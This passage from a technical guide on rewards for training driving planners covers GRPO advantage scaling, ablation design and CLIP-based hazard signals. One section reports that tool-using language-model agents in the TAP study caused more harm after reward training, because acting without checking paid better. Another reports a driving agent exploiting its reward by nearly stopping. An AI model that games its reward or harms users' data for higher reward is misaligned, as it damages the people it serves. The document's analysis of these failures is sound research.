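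Raising the penalty a hundredfold barely changes the advantage of the crash. The higher penalty favours edging out slightly, but only in groups that contain a crash. The advantages of the three attempts that edge out sum to −3.87 in a group without a crash and to at most +1.13 in a group with one, however large the penalty. At one crash per 500 fast passes, only about one group in 100 contains a crash. The agent therefore learns to pass fast at any penalty, and a designer who keeps raising $P$ will see almost no change in its behaviour.

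Without the division by $\sigma$, the size of the penalty affects learning again. A group with no crash pushes the agent away from edging out with a strength of 0.375, and a group with one crash pushes it towards edging out with a strength of $0.375P$. The two balance at a penalty of about 99, which is also where the two manoeuvres have the same average reward. However, learning then depends on rare, very large updates. Many training set-ups cap the size of an update, which again limits the effect of the penalty.

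*NoRD* (Rawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this change on a camera-based planner deliberately given little imitation training. GRPO with PDMS as the reward raised the planner's PDMS only from 76.7 to 77.2, while Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, raised it to 85.6. In most scenes, scores within a group varied widely, so GRPO divided by a large standard deviation, which shrank the updates. This is strong evidence that standardising can hold back learning in driving, but PDMS combines safety with progress, so the gain does not show how much the change reduced crashes.

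The problem comes from scaling each group separately. Dividing every advantage in a batch by one common number would leave the weight of a crash relative to progress unchanged. Another option is to standardise each reward term separately and then apply the weights, so that standardising can't cancel them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compared applying the weights before and after standardising in driving, and found a higher EPDMS when they were applied afterwards, whether they were equal, chosen by hand or adjusted by a constraint.

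### Multiplying the penalty by four and eight

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested larger penalties directly in *TAP*, but on language models doing office tasks with software tools, not on driving. They wrote 1,295 tasks in which a harmless-looking request is occasionally hazardous. In one, the agent must delete three old price tables, which in 10 percent of episodes hold the only copy of 1,126 approved prices. The agent can act without checking or check first, which has a small downside. The results table shows the percentage of hazardous episodes in which each of three models caused harm.

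| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| GRPO, penalty × 4 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| GRPO, penalty × 8 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| GRPO with a limit on harm | 99.1 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 |

Dong's team had chosen tasks in which acting directly earns 0.03 to 0.30 more on average than the best safe approach, so plain GRPO was maximising its reward correctly. The eightfold penalty should have reversed that advantage, because at the median hazard rate of 8 percent and the median penalty of 0.70, it adds about 0.39 to the average penalty for acting directly. Yet all three models caused more harm than before training. Limiting harm with a self-adjusting penalty did little better.

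TAP keeps the standardising but then gives the worst attempts exponentially more weight. With $z_i$ as the standardised reward and $G$ as the group size,

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}}, \qquad A_i = 1 - G\,w_i$$

In the first example, where seven attempts score 1, the crash gets an advantage of −6.87 and the others get +0.98. The ratio between them is the same as before, so the weighting only makes the update larger. It changes what the agent prefers when there are at least three outcomes, such as a quick success, a slower careful success and a disaster. In a group with a disaster, both kinds of success get nearly the same positive advantage, so the careful one loses little for being slow. TAP reduced harm in all three models and kept task completion within five points of GRPO's. However, OLMo improved by only 3 points over the untrained model, and nearly every result comes from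 a single training run.

The penalty also cancels out for any driving agent whose training standardises rewards within groups, but TAP may not benefit these agents. With groups of 32 and a hazard in 8 percent of episodes, more than nine groups in ten contain a hazardous episode. But in the van example, only one group in 100 contains a crash, so the groups without a crash would still outweigh those with one under TAP's formula. TAP also needs the hazard to vary between attempts at the same task, whereas in a replayed recording the pedestrian steps out in all eight attempts or in none. TAP's caution can also reduce performance. In a test on US investment returns from 1927 to 2025, it chose Treasury bills at 3.3 percent a year over shares at 12.2 percent, and a similarly cautious driving agent might stay behind the van.

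### When every attempt fails in the same way

If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the scene provides no learning signal. This happens in easy scenes where every attempt succeeds and in dangerous ones where every attempt crashes.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They edited real NAVSIM scenes so that a pedestrian or a stopped car appeared in the tested vehicle's path, 1.5 or 2 seconds ahead. They then sampled groups of paths from ReCogDrive, a camera-based planner, after its imitation training and before reinforcement learning on PDMS. Each row below covers 100 scenes. A group counts as reinforcing a safe path if at least one safe path in it scores above the group's average.

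| Object in the path | Any gradient, groups of 8 | Any gradient, groups of 32 | Safe path reinforced, groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 29% | 53% | 3% |
| Standing pedestrian | 9% | 26% | 1% |
| Stopped car | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 300 scenes | 12.7% | 26.3% | 1.3% |

Even with groups of 32, four times the size ReCogDrive normally uses, only 4 of 300 scenes would have reinforced a safe path. Another 75 produced a gradient that did not reinforce one. PDMS simulates how the car would follow each plan, and it often rewarded plans that led straight into the pedestrian because the simulated car missed or only grazed them.

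Reinforcement learning on ordinary scenes raised ReCogDrive's PDMS from 86.5 to 90.8. At speeds below 20 km/h, showing the model a stopped car made 4.9 percent more of its plans safe before reinforcement learning, but only 3.3 percent more afterwards.

### Remedies and their evidence

Adding hazardous scenes to training can make up for their rarity without distorting the objective, provided the episodes are reweighted. In two further sets of tasks, Dong and colleagues raised the share of hazardous episodes from 10 to 40 percent and multiplied their weight by 0.25 (and that of safe episodes by 1.5), so the average still reflected the true rate. Without such weights, a driving agent would learn to overestimate how often hazards occur, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. But the ReactBench-AD probe consisted entirely of hazardous scenes and still produced almost no useful signal,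 because the planner never tried braking hard. Yang and colleagues describe methods that make the planner's attempts more varied, for example by assigning it a different intention for each one.

Graded safety scores, such as the one in *RefineDrive*, help when every attempt crashes, because a later or milder failure scores higher. Theodoridis and colleagues ran their probe only with PDMS, so it is still unknown whether a graded score would have produced a useful signal in the stopped-car scenes. Graded scores can also exaggerate small differences under GRPO. A group whose scores run from 0.41 to 0.42 can produce as strong an update as one whose scores run from 0 to 2.5, because standardising gives both groups the same spread. *SCORP* (2026) therefore combines graded penalties with a check on each group's variance.

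The best-supported approach is to show the planner the right behaviour before reinforcement learning starts. Theodoridis and colleagues kept the recorded path in each edited scene and changed only the speed, so that the car braked at up to 8 m/s² and stopped a metre short of the object if it could. They mixed these examples with equal numbers of ordinary scenes and of scenes with the same objects beside the path, so that the planner would not learn to brake for every pedestrian. After 276 training steps, seeing the object made 41.4 percent more of the plans safe, compared with 0.5 percent before, and PDMS fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The planner also braked for animals, which it had never seen in training. The experiment tested only single four-second plans and stopped before reinforcement learning, which might have weakened the new reactions again.

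Sun and colleagues did continue, and their comparison in the previous section suggests that the correction stage protected the collision score during reinforcement learning. The correction stage on its own had raised PDMS only from 87.7 to 88.6. Its training examples came from failures on ordinary NAVSIM scenes, so these results provide little evidence about emergencies.

Gigaflow's remedy was to discard samples with little learning signal. It trains with PPO, where a second network predicts the return and the advantage measures how far the outcome departed from that prediction. On a straight, empty road the prediction is nearly perfect, so the advantage is close to zero. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues dropped every step whose advantage was smaller in magnitude than 1 percent of a running average of the largest advantages, which removed about 80 percent of the data. Training ran 2.3 times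 as fast, and they report that the policies were also more robust. The method suits a simulator that produces enormous amounts of driving, because the filter can only keep rare events that the simulator has already produced. It also needs a moderate crash penalty. If a crash had an advantage of −1,000, the threshold would be near 10 and the filter could remove most of what the agent learns about progress.

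The equivalent for GRPO is to discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) credits to the DAPO method. Rawal and colleagues consider such filtering generally too computationally demanding for driving simulation. It would also have removed all the stopped-car scenes from training.

### What to log during training

The usual training curves don't reveal these failures. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that loss and accuracy can look stable after the updates have stopped having any effect. In *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trained a model to answer questions about driving scenes, the average reward rose from −2.75 to 2.75 over 500 steps, while the share of groups in which every attempt earned the same reward reached 100 percent. The paper suggests giving safety-critical questions a larger weight.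 Under GRPO that would change little, because every attempt in a group answers the same question, and standardising the rewards cancels a weight they all share.

The most useful number to log is the share of groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. Designers should log it separately for hazardous and routine scenes, and for groups that all succeed and groups that all fail. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses a slightly broader measure, the share of advantages between −0.1 and 0.1, which also includes attempts that have very little effect on the update. Designers should also log how many crashes and near misses each update contains. If most updates contain none, changing the penalty won't help until the training scenes change.

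A gradient can still point the wrong way, so it helps to record how often a safe path scores above its group's average, judging safety by a rule other than the reward. For scenes where this almost never happens, Yang and colleagues suggest checking how the best score among $N$ attempts changes as $N$ grows. If that score soon stops improving, the policy is not producing the right manoeuvre, and it needs demonstrations or more varied attempts before a new reward can help.

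Crash rates should be reported with speed and distance. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compared its system with an agent that had a seemingly good collision rate of 0.083, but other curves showed that this agent had almost stopped moving and collided extremely often per kilometre.

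## Designing and reading an ablation of reward terms

In an *ablation*, researchers retrain the agent with part of the reward removed or changed and measure how its driving differs. Papers use ablations to justify the terms in a reward, so they are worth reading before copying a reward. The results are easy to misread because they depend on which combinations of terms the researchers tested, which score they used and how many times they repeated the training.

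### Remove, add, combine or sweep

The simplest design removes one term at a time from the full reward to test whether the agent needs it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, calls this leave-one-out. With three terms, it takes four training runs. *DriveMLP* (2026), a planner tested on nuPlan, scored 90.4 with its full reward and 87.4 without the speed term. When the researchers kept every term but stopped normalising the distance term, the score fell to 50.5, so how one term is scaled can matter far more than whether another is present.

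A designer can also start from a bare reward and add terms one at a time. This shows how much the score changes with each term, but the size of each change depends on which terms were already there. Training every combination avoids that problem but takes more runs, eight for three terms and sixteen for four.

A sweep varies the weight of one term and holds the others fixed. *Driving is a Game* (2025), which describes a planner that predicts how other drivers will respond to it, reports both a sweep and a set of removals. Changing the weights had little effect on the score, but removing terms lowered it noticeably, with the largest drop for progress. Removing the collision terms lowered the score more on a second benchmark with more interaction between vehicles. A collision term can seem unnecessary because the test scenes offer few chances for a collision.

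Removing a term also changes the balance among the terms that remain. In the van example, removing the hazard term cuts the total penalty for edging out from 70 points to 10. The agent may then drive more boldly because risk has become cheap, and a larger collision penalty might have restrained it just as well. To find out, the designer has to sweep the collision penalty with the hazard term removed. (Matching the old total for edging out would take a penalty of 700,000 per crash.)

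### When two terms do the same job

Suppose a team trains an agent with each combination of three reward terms, for progress, safety and hazards. The invented figures below show the percentage of test drives that arrive without a crash.

| Safety and hazard terms | No progress term | With progress term |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 40 |
| Safety only | 0 | 90 |
| Hazard only | 0 | 85 |
| Both | 0 | 91 |

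The hazard term raises the result from 40 to 85 when the safety term is absent, but by only one point when the safety term is present. Removing one term at a time from the full reward shows only the smaller effect. The result is 90 without the hazard term, 85 without the safety term and 0 without the progress term, and most designers would drop the hazard term on that evidence.

The *interaction* measures this dependence. If $J$ is the result of training with a given set of terms, then for two terms

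$$I = J(\text{both}) - J(\text{first only}) - J(\text{second only}) + J(\text{neither})$$

With the progress term present, the interaction between safety and hazard is 91 − 90 − 85 + 40 = −44. The negative sign means that the terms overlap, so together they add much less than the sum of what each adds alone. A positive interaction means that each term is more effective when the other is present. Without the hazard term, the interaction between progress and safety is 90 − 40 − 0 + 0 = +50, because a safety term doesn't help if the car never starts moving.

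The interaction between two reward terms can depend on which other terms are present. For example, the interaction between the safety and hazard terms is −44 with a progress term and 0 without one. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of recommender systems, handles this by calculating the interaction between two components separately for each setting of a third.

The same table shows why adding terms in sequence can mislead. If the team adds safety before hazard, safety gets credit for 50 points and hazard for 1. In the opposite order, hazard gets 45 and safety 6. Averaging over the two orders gives safety 28 and hazard 23. This is fairer, but the averages don't correspond to any reward that anybody would train.

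The overlap matters because an agent can learn nothing from a collision penalty, as the previous section described. In that case, it may learn caution only from the hazard term, even though that term seemed to be worth only one point.

Differences in success rates exaggerate this kind of overlap when the rates are near 100 percent. In the example, the safety term alone cuts failures from 60 percent to 10, a factor of six, and the hazard term alone cuts them to 15, a factor of four. If each term had its full effect whatever else was present, the two together would cut failures by a factor of 24, to 2.5 percent. The interaction would still be 97.5 − 90 − 85 + 40 = −37.5, because the success rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Repeating the calculation with ratios of failure rates is a useful check before calling a term redundant. Here the failure rate with both terms is 9 percent rather than 2.5,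 so the terms overlap by that measure too.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) makes the same argument against changing one component at a time, and saves money by running only 8 of the 16 combinations of its four components. These eight separate the effect of each component from the interactions between pairs, but they don't separate the pairwise interactions from one another, so a designer can't use them to find out whether the safety and hazard terms overlap. For reward terms, it is better to keep progress on in every run and train the four combinations of safety and hazard, since runs without progress mostly confirm that the car stays parked.

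### Safety terms first, then progress and comfort

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, trained a planner, ZTRS, on rewards alone, without showing it what the human driver did in each scene. ZTRS chooses among 16,384 fixed four-second paths. Training uses the reward of every path in every scene, so it doesn't depend on the agent trying a good one by chance. The reward is EPDMS, and the researchers switched on its parts in three steps. In this ablation, safety includes the TTC and lane-keeping subscores.

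| Subscore | Safety | Safety and progress | Safety, progress and comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.6 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| On the road | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Right direction | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Traffic lights | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Progress | 63.3 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| TTC | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| Lane keeping | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| History comfort | 79.8 | 96.0 | 98.2 |
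| Extended comfort | 24.5 | 49.8 | 77.2 |
| EPDMS | 72.0 | 82.4 | 85.3 |

Adding progress to the reward raised the total by 10.4 points, but only about half of that came from the progress subscore. With the EPDMS weights applied to these averages, the extra progress adds 6.4 points before the gates apply, and the two comfort subscores, which were not yet in the reward, add another 5.2. Comfort likely improved because a safety-only reward gives many paths the same score, so the planner switches between them from one moment to the next, which extended comfort penalises. A progress term would break those ties.

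The effect of the reward may be even larger than these figures show. When ZTRS picks a path, it also uses separate outputs that predict the subscores. If these outputs still covered progress and comfort in the safety-only run, they would have made the chosen paths closer to ordinary driving.

The 2.9-point gain in the total from the comfort step overstates the improvement. The collision subscore falls from 98.4 to 97.8, equivalent to about 73 more scenes with an at-fault collision in a test of 12,146, possibly because smoothness terms discourage hard braking. Li and colleagues conclude that the complete reward lets ZTRS "prioritize safety", although it has the worst collision subscore of the three. The last column also includes a penalty for abrupt changes of plan. With EPDMS alone as the reward, the total was 84.2 and the collision subscore 97.5, so the penalty accounts for 1.1 of the 2.9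 points.

Whether the comfort step counts as a gain depends on the test. EPDMS includes extended comfort, so rewarding a planner for extended comfort raises its EPDMS. PDMS leaves it out, and computing PDMS from the same subscores gives about 89.5 before the comfort step and 89.3 after. When the same score serves as both reward and test, an ablation will tend to make each term in that score look useful.

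Li and colleagues also tested the full version of ZTRS on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark with 345 scenarios. According to the results table, it scored 32.9, against 28.2 for a similar planner trained with human demonstrations. This is good evidence that ZTRS had learned more than how to exploit open-loop scoring. But the comparison did not include the versions with fewer reward terms, so it can't show which terms helped in closed loop.

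### Progress at the expense of collisions

In *CAR-VLA*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) began with a camera-based model that already drove well from supervised training, then added reward terms one after another. The basic reward is PDMS, or zero if the model's answer is not in the required format. A geometry term rewards paths that end near where the human driver's path ended. A reasoning term rewards the model for correctly judging the scene's complexity and risk, and for writing reasoning that resembles a reference text.

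| Subscore | Before RL | Basic reward | Plus geometry | Plus reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.6 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| On the road | 96.6 | 95.5 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Right direction | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Traffic lights | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 86.3 | 93.5 | 88.2 | 89.0 |
| TTC | 98.0 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Lane keeping | 97.4 | 96.2 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
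| History comfort | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Extended comfort | 86.0 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| EPDMS | 88.5 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 90.3 |

The basic reward raised progress by 7.2 points and lowered every other subscore. The collision subscore fell from 98.6 to 97.1, which roughly doubled its shortfall from 100. The combined value of the four gates (the first four rows), calculated from these averages, fell from about 94.7 to 91.5 percent. This outweighs the rise in the weighted terms from 92.8 to 94.3.

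The later terms recovered most of what the basic reward had lost, and the final total is 1.8 points above the starting model's. But the collision and TTC subscores are both 0.1 below the starting model's. The overall gain comes mainly from more progress and fewer departures from the road, which the totals alone don't show.

It is also unclear how to divide the credit between geometry and reasoning. Adding geometry raised the score by 2.5 points, and then adding reasoning raised it by another 0.6, but nobody trained the basic reward with reasoning alone. If that run had scored 87.8, the two terms would have no interaction. If it had scored 89.7, the interaction would be −1.9, and reasoning would have shown the same 2.5-point gain as geometry if it had been added first. Chen and colleagues claim a benefit only "within the reported reward sequence".

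The geometry step also changes the balance of the reward. The weights are 0.7 for driving, 0.2 for geometry and 0.1 for reasoning, and the training algorithm, a relative of GRPO, normalises the total within each group of attempts. PDMS therefore has 100 percent of the weight in the basic reward, 78 percent after the geometry step and 70 percent at the end. Some of the fall in progress from 93.5 to 88.2 could come from PDMS's smaller share of the weight. Testing the geometry term at several weights would help separate the two explanations.

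One ablation in *CAR-VLA* tests all four combinations of including or omitting an early training stage and reinforcement learning. The model scored 88.1 with neither, 88.5 with the early stage, 89.9 with reinforcement learning and 90.3 with both. The interaction is 90.3 − 88.5 − 89.9 + 88.1 = 0, so it is reasonable here to credit the early stage with a fixed 0.4 points and reinforcement learning with a fixed 1.8 points.

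*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows the same trade-off between progress and collisions. It compares three planners, one trained to match human paths, one to favour paths with a high PDMS, and one to do both. The PDMS-only planner made the most progress (85.9) but had the worst collision and TTC subscores (95.3 and 88.7). Its PDMS was 87.2, while the planner trained on both signals reached 88.8, so training on the test score alone does not guarantee the best test score. The planner that only matched human paths scored 82.5, largely because it left the road more often.

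Counting the comparison in *RefineDrive*, three teams with different models and training methods found that their planners made more progress and collided more when PDMS was the only driving reward. Their agreement is more convincing than any single ablation. Two of the teams limited the increase in collisions by rewarding similarity to human driving, which is worth trying for anyone who trains on PDMS.

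### Few crashes and few completed routes

*DriveVLM-RL* uses a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to help estimate how safe the scene looks, and this estimate sets a target speed. The reward is the product of four factors, which measure how well the car matches that speed, stays near the lane centre, points along the road and avoids swaying. If the car collides, the agent receives a large penalty instead. One ablation removes the link to the car's motion and rewards the agent only for being in scenes that look safe. Another sets the collision penalty to zero. The researchers tested each version on ten routes in CARLA.

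| Measure | Full reward | No coupling | No collision penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average speed (km/h) | 14.5 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Distance per route (m) | 187 | 132 | 150 |
| Route completion | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Success rate | 57% | 40% | 50% |
| Collisions per route | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Speed at collision (km/h) | 1.75 | 9.46 | 0.69 |

The agent without the coupling collided least often but reached its destination on only 40 percent of the routes. The paper calls this "defensive stagnation" and explains that the agent can earn its reward by remaining nearly stationary. That would be a natural result of such a reward, but the figures don't show it, since the agent drove at almost the same average speed as the full version and covered 70 percent of the distance. Even per kilometre, it collided less often than the full version, about 0.8 times compared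 with 1.1.

These differences are also too small to interpret. With ten routes and one training run, 0.10 collisions per route is a single collision, so the speed of 9.46 km/h comes from one impact. For the full version, the reported mean and standard deviation fit only 0, 1 and 5 collisions in the three runs. Its successes must have been 4, 6 and 7 out of ten. The agent without the coupling had 1 collision and 4 successes, both within the full version's ranges.

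The ablation would be hard to interpret even with more runs, because it removes all four motion factors at once and apparently the collision penalty too. The paper argues that multiplying the factors works better than adding them. A test of that claim would keep the same factors but add them instead of multiplying them.

Setting the collision penalty to zero had little effect on the results, but this doesn't show that the agent needs no penalty, because hitting a vehicle still ended the drive during training and the agent lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards. Only collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists went unpenalized. The agent averaged 476 of these over its training, against 556 for an agent rewarded mainly for smooth driving. The standard deviation across the three *DriveVLM-RL* runs was 176, so this is weak evidence that the scene-safety signal protects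 people on its own.

Agents trained with LORD, which penalises resemblance to a described danger, almost stopped moving, like the agent from the same experiments mentioned in the previous section. The LORD agents had 0.07 collisions per route, a third as many as the full *DriveVLM-RL* agent, but they covered only 4.1 metres per route, so they had 17 collisions per kilometre.

### How large a difference has to be

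Some of the difference between two rows of an ablation comes from which scenes are in the test. *SUV* (2026) reports a PDMS of 90.84 over 12,146 NAVSIM scenes, with a standard deviation of 17.84 between scenes. The standard error of the mean is $17.84/\sqrt{12{,}146} = 0.16$, so a 95 percent interval is roughly 90.5 to 91.2. Six evaluations with the same random seed all gave 90.84, but that only confirms that the software is repeatable.

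The calculation treats scenes as independent, but NAVSIM takes them from 136 recorded driving logs, and scenes from the same log resemble each other. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore resamples whole logs 5,000 times to measure how much the difference between two models varies. It compares the models scene by scene, which removes the variation caused by some scenes being harder than others. This matters because the five best earlier models in its comparison are within 0.83 PDMS points of each other.

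Planners that sample their paths add more noise. In the five models Fu and colleagues tested, changing only the random seed used in evaluation moved PDMS by 0.12 to 0.18. Using the correct answers to pick the best of six sampled paths raised it by 0.90 to 1.34, more than the gap between the models. The gates are partly responsible, since two paths less than a metre apart can differ by 50 points if only one of them touches something. The rows of an ablation can't be fairly compared if some use a single path and others the best of several.

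Neither kind of interval covers the variation between training runs, which differs enormously from one method to another:

| System | Training runs | Spread in total score |
|---|---|---|
| CLOVER | 3 | under 0.02 PDMS |
| ZTRS | 2 | 0.2 EPDMS |
| ExecDiffuser | 5 | 0.7 PDMS |
| REINFORCE, tested with ZTRS | 2 | 2.4 EPDMS |

*CLOVER* (2026) can reasonably report single runs. For *ExecDiffuser* (2026), the standard deviation between runs is 0.29, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.41, and chance could easily produce gaps of up to about 0.8. If *CAR-VLA* varied as much, the 0.6-point difference for its reasoning term could be chance, but the 2.5-point difference for its geometry term would be too large for that. With REINFORCE, a simpler training algorithm that Li and colleagues used for comparison, a one-point gap would not be meaningful.

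A small gain can be believable if it recurs across seeds. *NativeDrive* (2026) repeated an ablation of its visual training tasks with three seeds and found that one task added 0.41 PDMS on average, with a gain for every seed. If the task had no effect, all three seeds would still show a gain one time in eight, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Closed-loop tests are noisier, because they have fewer routes and small changes build up. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) ran CARLA repeatedly with the same agent and traffic seed, and got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine produced different results. One drive per route therefore gives only a sample of the possible scores, even with every seed fixed.

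Small gains are hard to interpret in ablations such as the one in *MindDrive* (2025), which added penalties for collisions, red lights, leaving the route and ignoring stop signs, in that order. The success rate on Bench2Drive's 220 routes rose from 49.3 percent to 50.7, 51.5, 51.9 and finally 55.1. The first three gains amount to about three routes, two routes and one. With only 220 routes and a success rate near 50 percent, the standard error is 3.4 points. The 49.3 percent is also from the model before any reinforcement learning, so the first gain combines the effect of starting that training with the effect of the collision penalty.

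The individual skills in that ablation vary even more. Success at overtaking went from 67 percent to 71, 58, 73 and 76 over successive steps, which fits 30, 32, 26, 33 and 34 successes on 45 routes. The paper attributes the fall to 58 percent to conflicting signals from the red-light penalty, but the fall amounts to six routes and disappears at the next step, so it may be chance. The average over five skills rose by 3.8 points when the collision penalty was added, and 3.3 of those points came from giving way, which the benchmark seems to test on only about ten routes.

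Collision counts need particular care because they are small. *MOVER* (2026) compared planners on recorded scenes and counted 18 collisions for one version and 29 for another, out of 15,357 checks each. The first count is 38 percent lower, but an exact test gives a 0.14 probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Testing many subscores also makes false alarms more likely. Three ablation rows with ten subscores each give 30 comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent threshold one or two would look significant even if no reward term had any effect.

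A designer can work out in advance how many training runs an ablation needs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, then an 80 percent chance of detecting it takes roughly

$$n_{\text{difference}} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}, \qquad n_{\text{interaction}} \approx \frac{31\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each version. An interaction needs twice as many because it combines the noise of four results instead of two. With the 0.29 of *ExecDiffuser* and a difference of half a point, removing one term takes six runs with it and six without. Measuring an interaction of the same size takes eleven runs of each of four versions, or 44 in all. Few teams can afford that for every pair of terms, so it makes sense to choose the pair most likely to overlap, which in a driving reward is usually the collision penalty and the hazard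 term.

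## Testing whether a hazard term responds to hazards

An ablation can show that a hazard term improves driving without showing why. A term that slowed the car everywhere, or added the same small bonus at every step, might also lower the crash rate. This is hardly a concern for time to collision, because a simple formula computes it from positions and speeds that anyone can check. It matters much more for a learned hazard term, which a neural network computes from an image.

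### Turning captions into a hazard signal

Many of these terms use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. CLIP converts an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers of the same length. Training made the lists similar when the sentence described the image, so their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how well the sentence fits the image.

*VLM-RL* (2024) turned this into a driving reward by comparing a top-down image $x$ of the scene with two captions:

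$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sim}(x, \text{safe}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sim}(x, \text{danger})$$

The safe caption is "the road is clear with no car accidents", and the danger caption describes two cars that have collided. $R$ sets a target speed, so the car should slow down when the scene looks dangerous. The differences in similarity are tiny, and *VLM-RL* maps the range from −0.03 to 0 onto target speeds from a standstill to top speed.

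Wasif and colleagues use the captions "the car is about to crash" and "no collisions occur", and a second model generates new captions when the scene looks unfamiliar. *DriveVLM-RL*, from the team behind *VLM-RL*, adds a detector for pedestrians, cyclists and animals. When the detector finds one, a larger model uses several recent frames to describe the risk, and this description becomes the danger caption.

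The case for such signals is reasonable. A pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping off it are almost equally far from the car, and *DriveVLM-RL* argues that a distance formula can't tell them apart. The large models run only during training, so they don't delay the finished car's decisions. On the test routes from the previous section, *DriveVLM-RL* reports a success rate of 57 percent for its agent, against 40 percent for *VLM-RL*, which collided at almost six times the speed. It also reports that its agent had the slowest collisions in four towns absent from training, although the agent completed only 6 percent of routes there, against 14 percent for one rewarded mainly for smooth driving.

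Wasif and colleagues add that their scores on 10,000 real dash-cam images had nearly the same distribution as in simulation. That is weak evidence, because a score that was always 0.5 would match perfectly. *VLM-RL* also includes a proof that maximising its reward leads to safe driving, but the proof assumes that CLIP accurately captures what is in the scene. Crash rates and completed routes can't test that assumption, because they measure the finished policy rather than the signal it was trained on.

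### A gain without any warning

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, published in September, looked at both the policy and the signal. Their agent earned a bonus at each step equal to 0.1 times the similarity to safe captions (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) times a confidence weight $\kappa$ (kappa). The weight depends on how much better one group of captions fits than the other:

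$$m = s_{+} - s_{-}, \qquad \kappa = \left|\frac{2}{1+e^{-100m}} - 1\right|$$

Here $s_+$ is the average similarity to four safe captions and $s_-$ is the average similarity to four dangerous ones. If both groups fit equally well, $\kappa$ is 0. A margin $m$ of 0.01 gives a $\kappa$ of 0.46, and a margin of 0.03 gives 0.91. Because of the absolute value, a frame that clearly matched the dangerous captions would also get a high weight.

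The bonus was tested in MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles roads from blocks, at three levels of difficulty. The simulator assigns a cost to collisions and similar events. An episode counts as a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, four times the limit that the training algorithm is meant to enforce.

| Setting | Training runs of each | Catastrophes without signal | With signal | 95% interval for the change, in points |
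|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

Researchers who tested only the hard setting could have reported 39 percent fewer catastrophes. The size of that reduction is also uncertain. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated the hard setting with five new runs of the same design, the catastrophe rate with the signal was 27.6 percent.

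The separate purpose of the danger captions was to raise the self-adjusting crash penalty when scenes looked risky, but they had almost no effect. Their contribution never exceeded 0.005, while the gap between cost and budget was typically about 15. The algorithm also averaged the danger score over 20,000 steps before using it, which would have removed the information about when hazards occurred even if the detector were perfect.

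The researchers then tested whether CLIP scores give advance warning of contact in FormulaOne, a simulated race track with walls and barriers. They calculated how often each score was higher shortly before contact than at another contact-free moment. A useful danger score should be higher before contact well over half the time. All 96 estimates, covering several scores and time spans, lay between 15 and 50 percent. Even the similarity to the dangerous captions tended to be lower before a crash. A fall in $\kappa$ before contact still shrinks the bonus at the right moment, so $\kappa$ could still have been responding to the hazard.

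### What makes the score fall before a crash

In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, a follow-up published in October, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) investigated what the score responds to. They recorded drives by policies that had never received the score and calculated it afterwards. Training on the score would have changed how the policies drove, and therefore which crashes happened.

Three policies drove 180 episodes of FormulaOne and had 130 contacts that followed at least 20 contact-free steps. Before these contacts, $\kappa$ was about 0.16 lower than in contact-free moments from the same episodes, and the drop began about 20 steps (0.8 seconds) ahead. When the moments were matched on distance, direction and time to contact, $\kappa$ was still 0.13 to 0.15 lower. So $\kappa$ carries some information about upcoming contacts beyond how close the obstacles are.

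A hazard detector should respond more strongly as the barrier gets closer. Instead, the fall in the score stayed flat as the barrier got closer, and it was larger when the nearest hazard was far away. The figures below are in standard deviations of the score within an episode.

| Situation before contact | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest hazard far | −1.37 | −1.79 to −0.96 |
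| Nearest hazard near | −0.34 | −1.07 to +0.33 |
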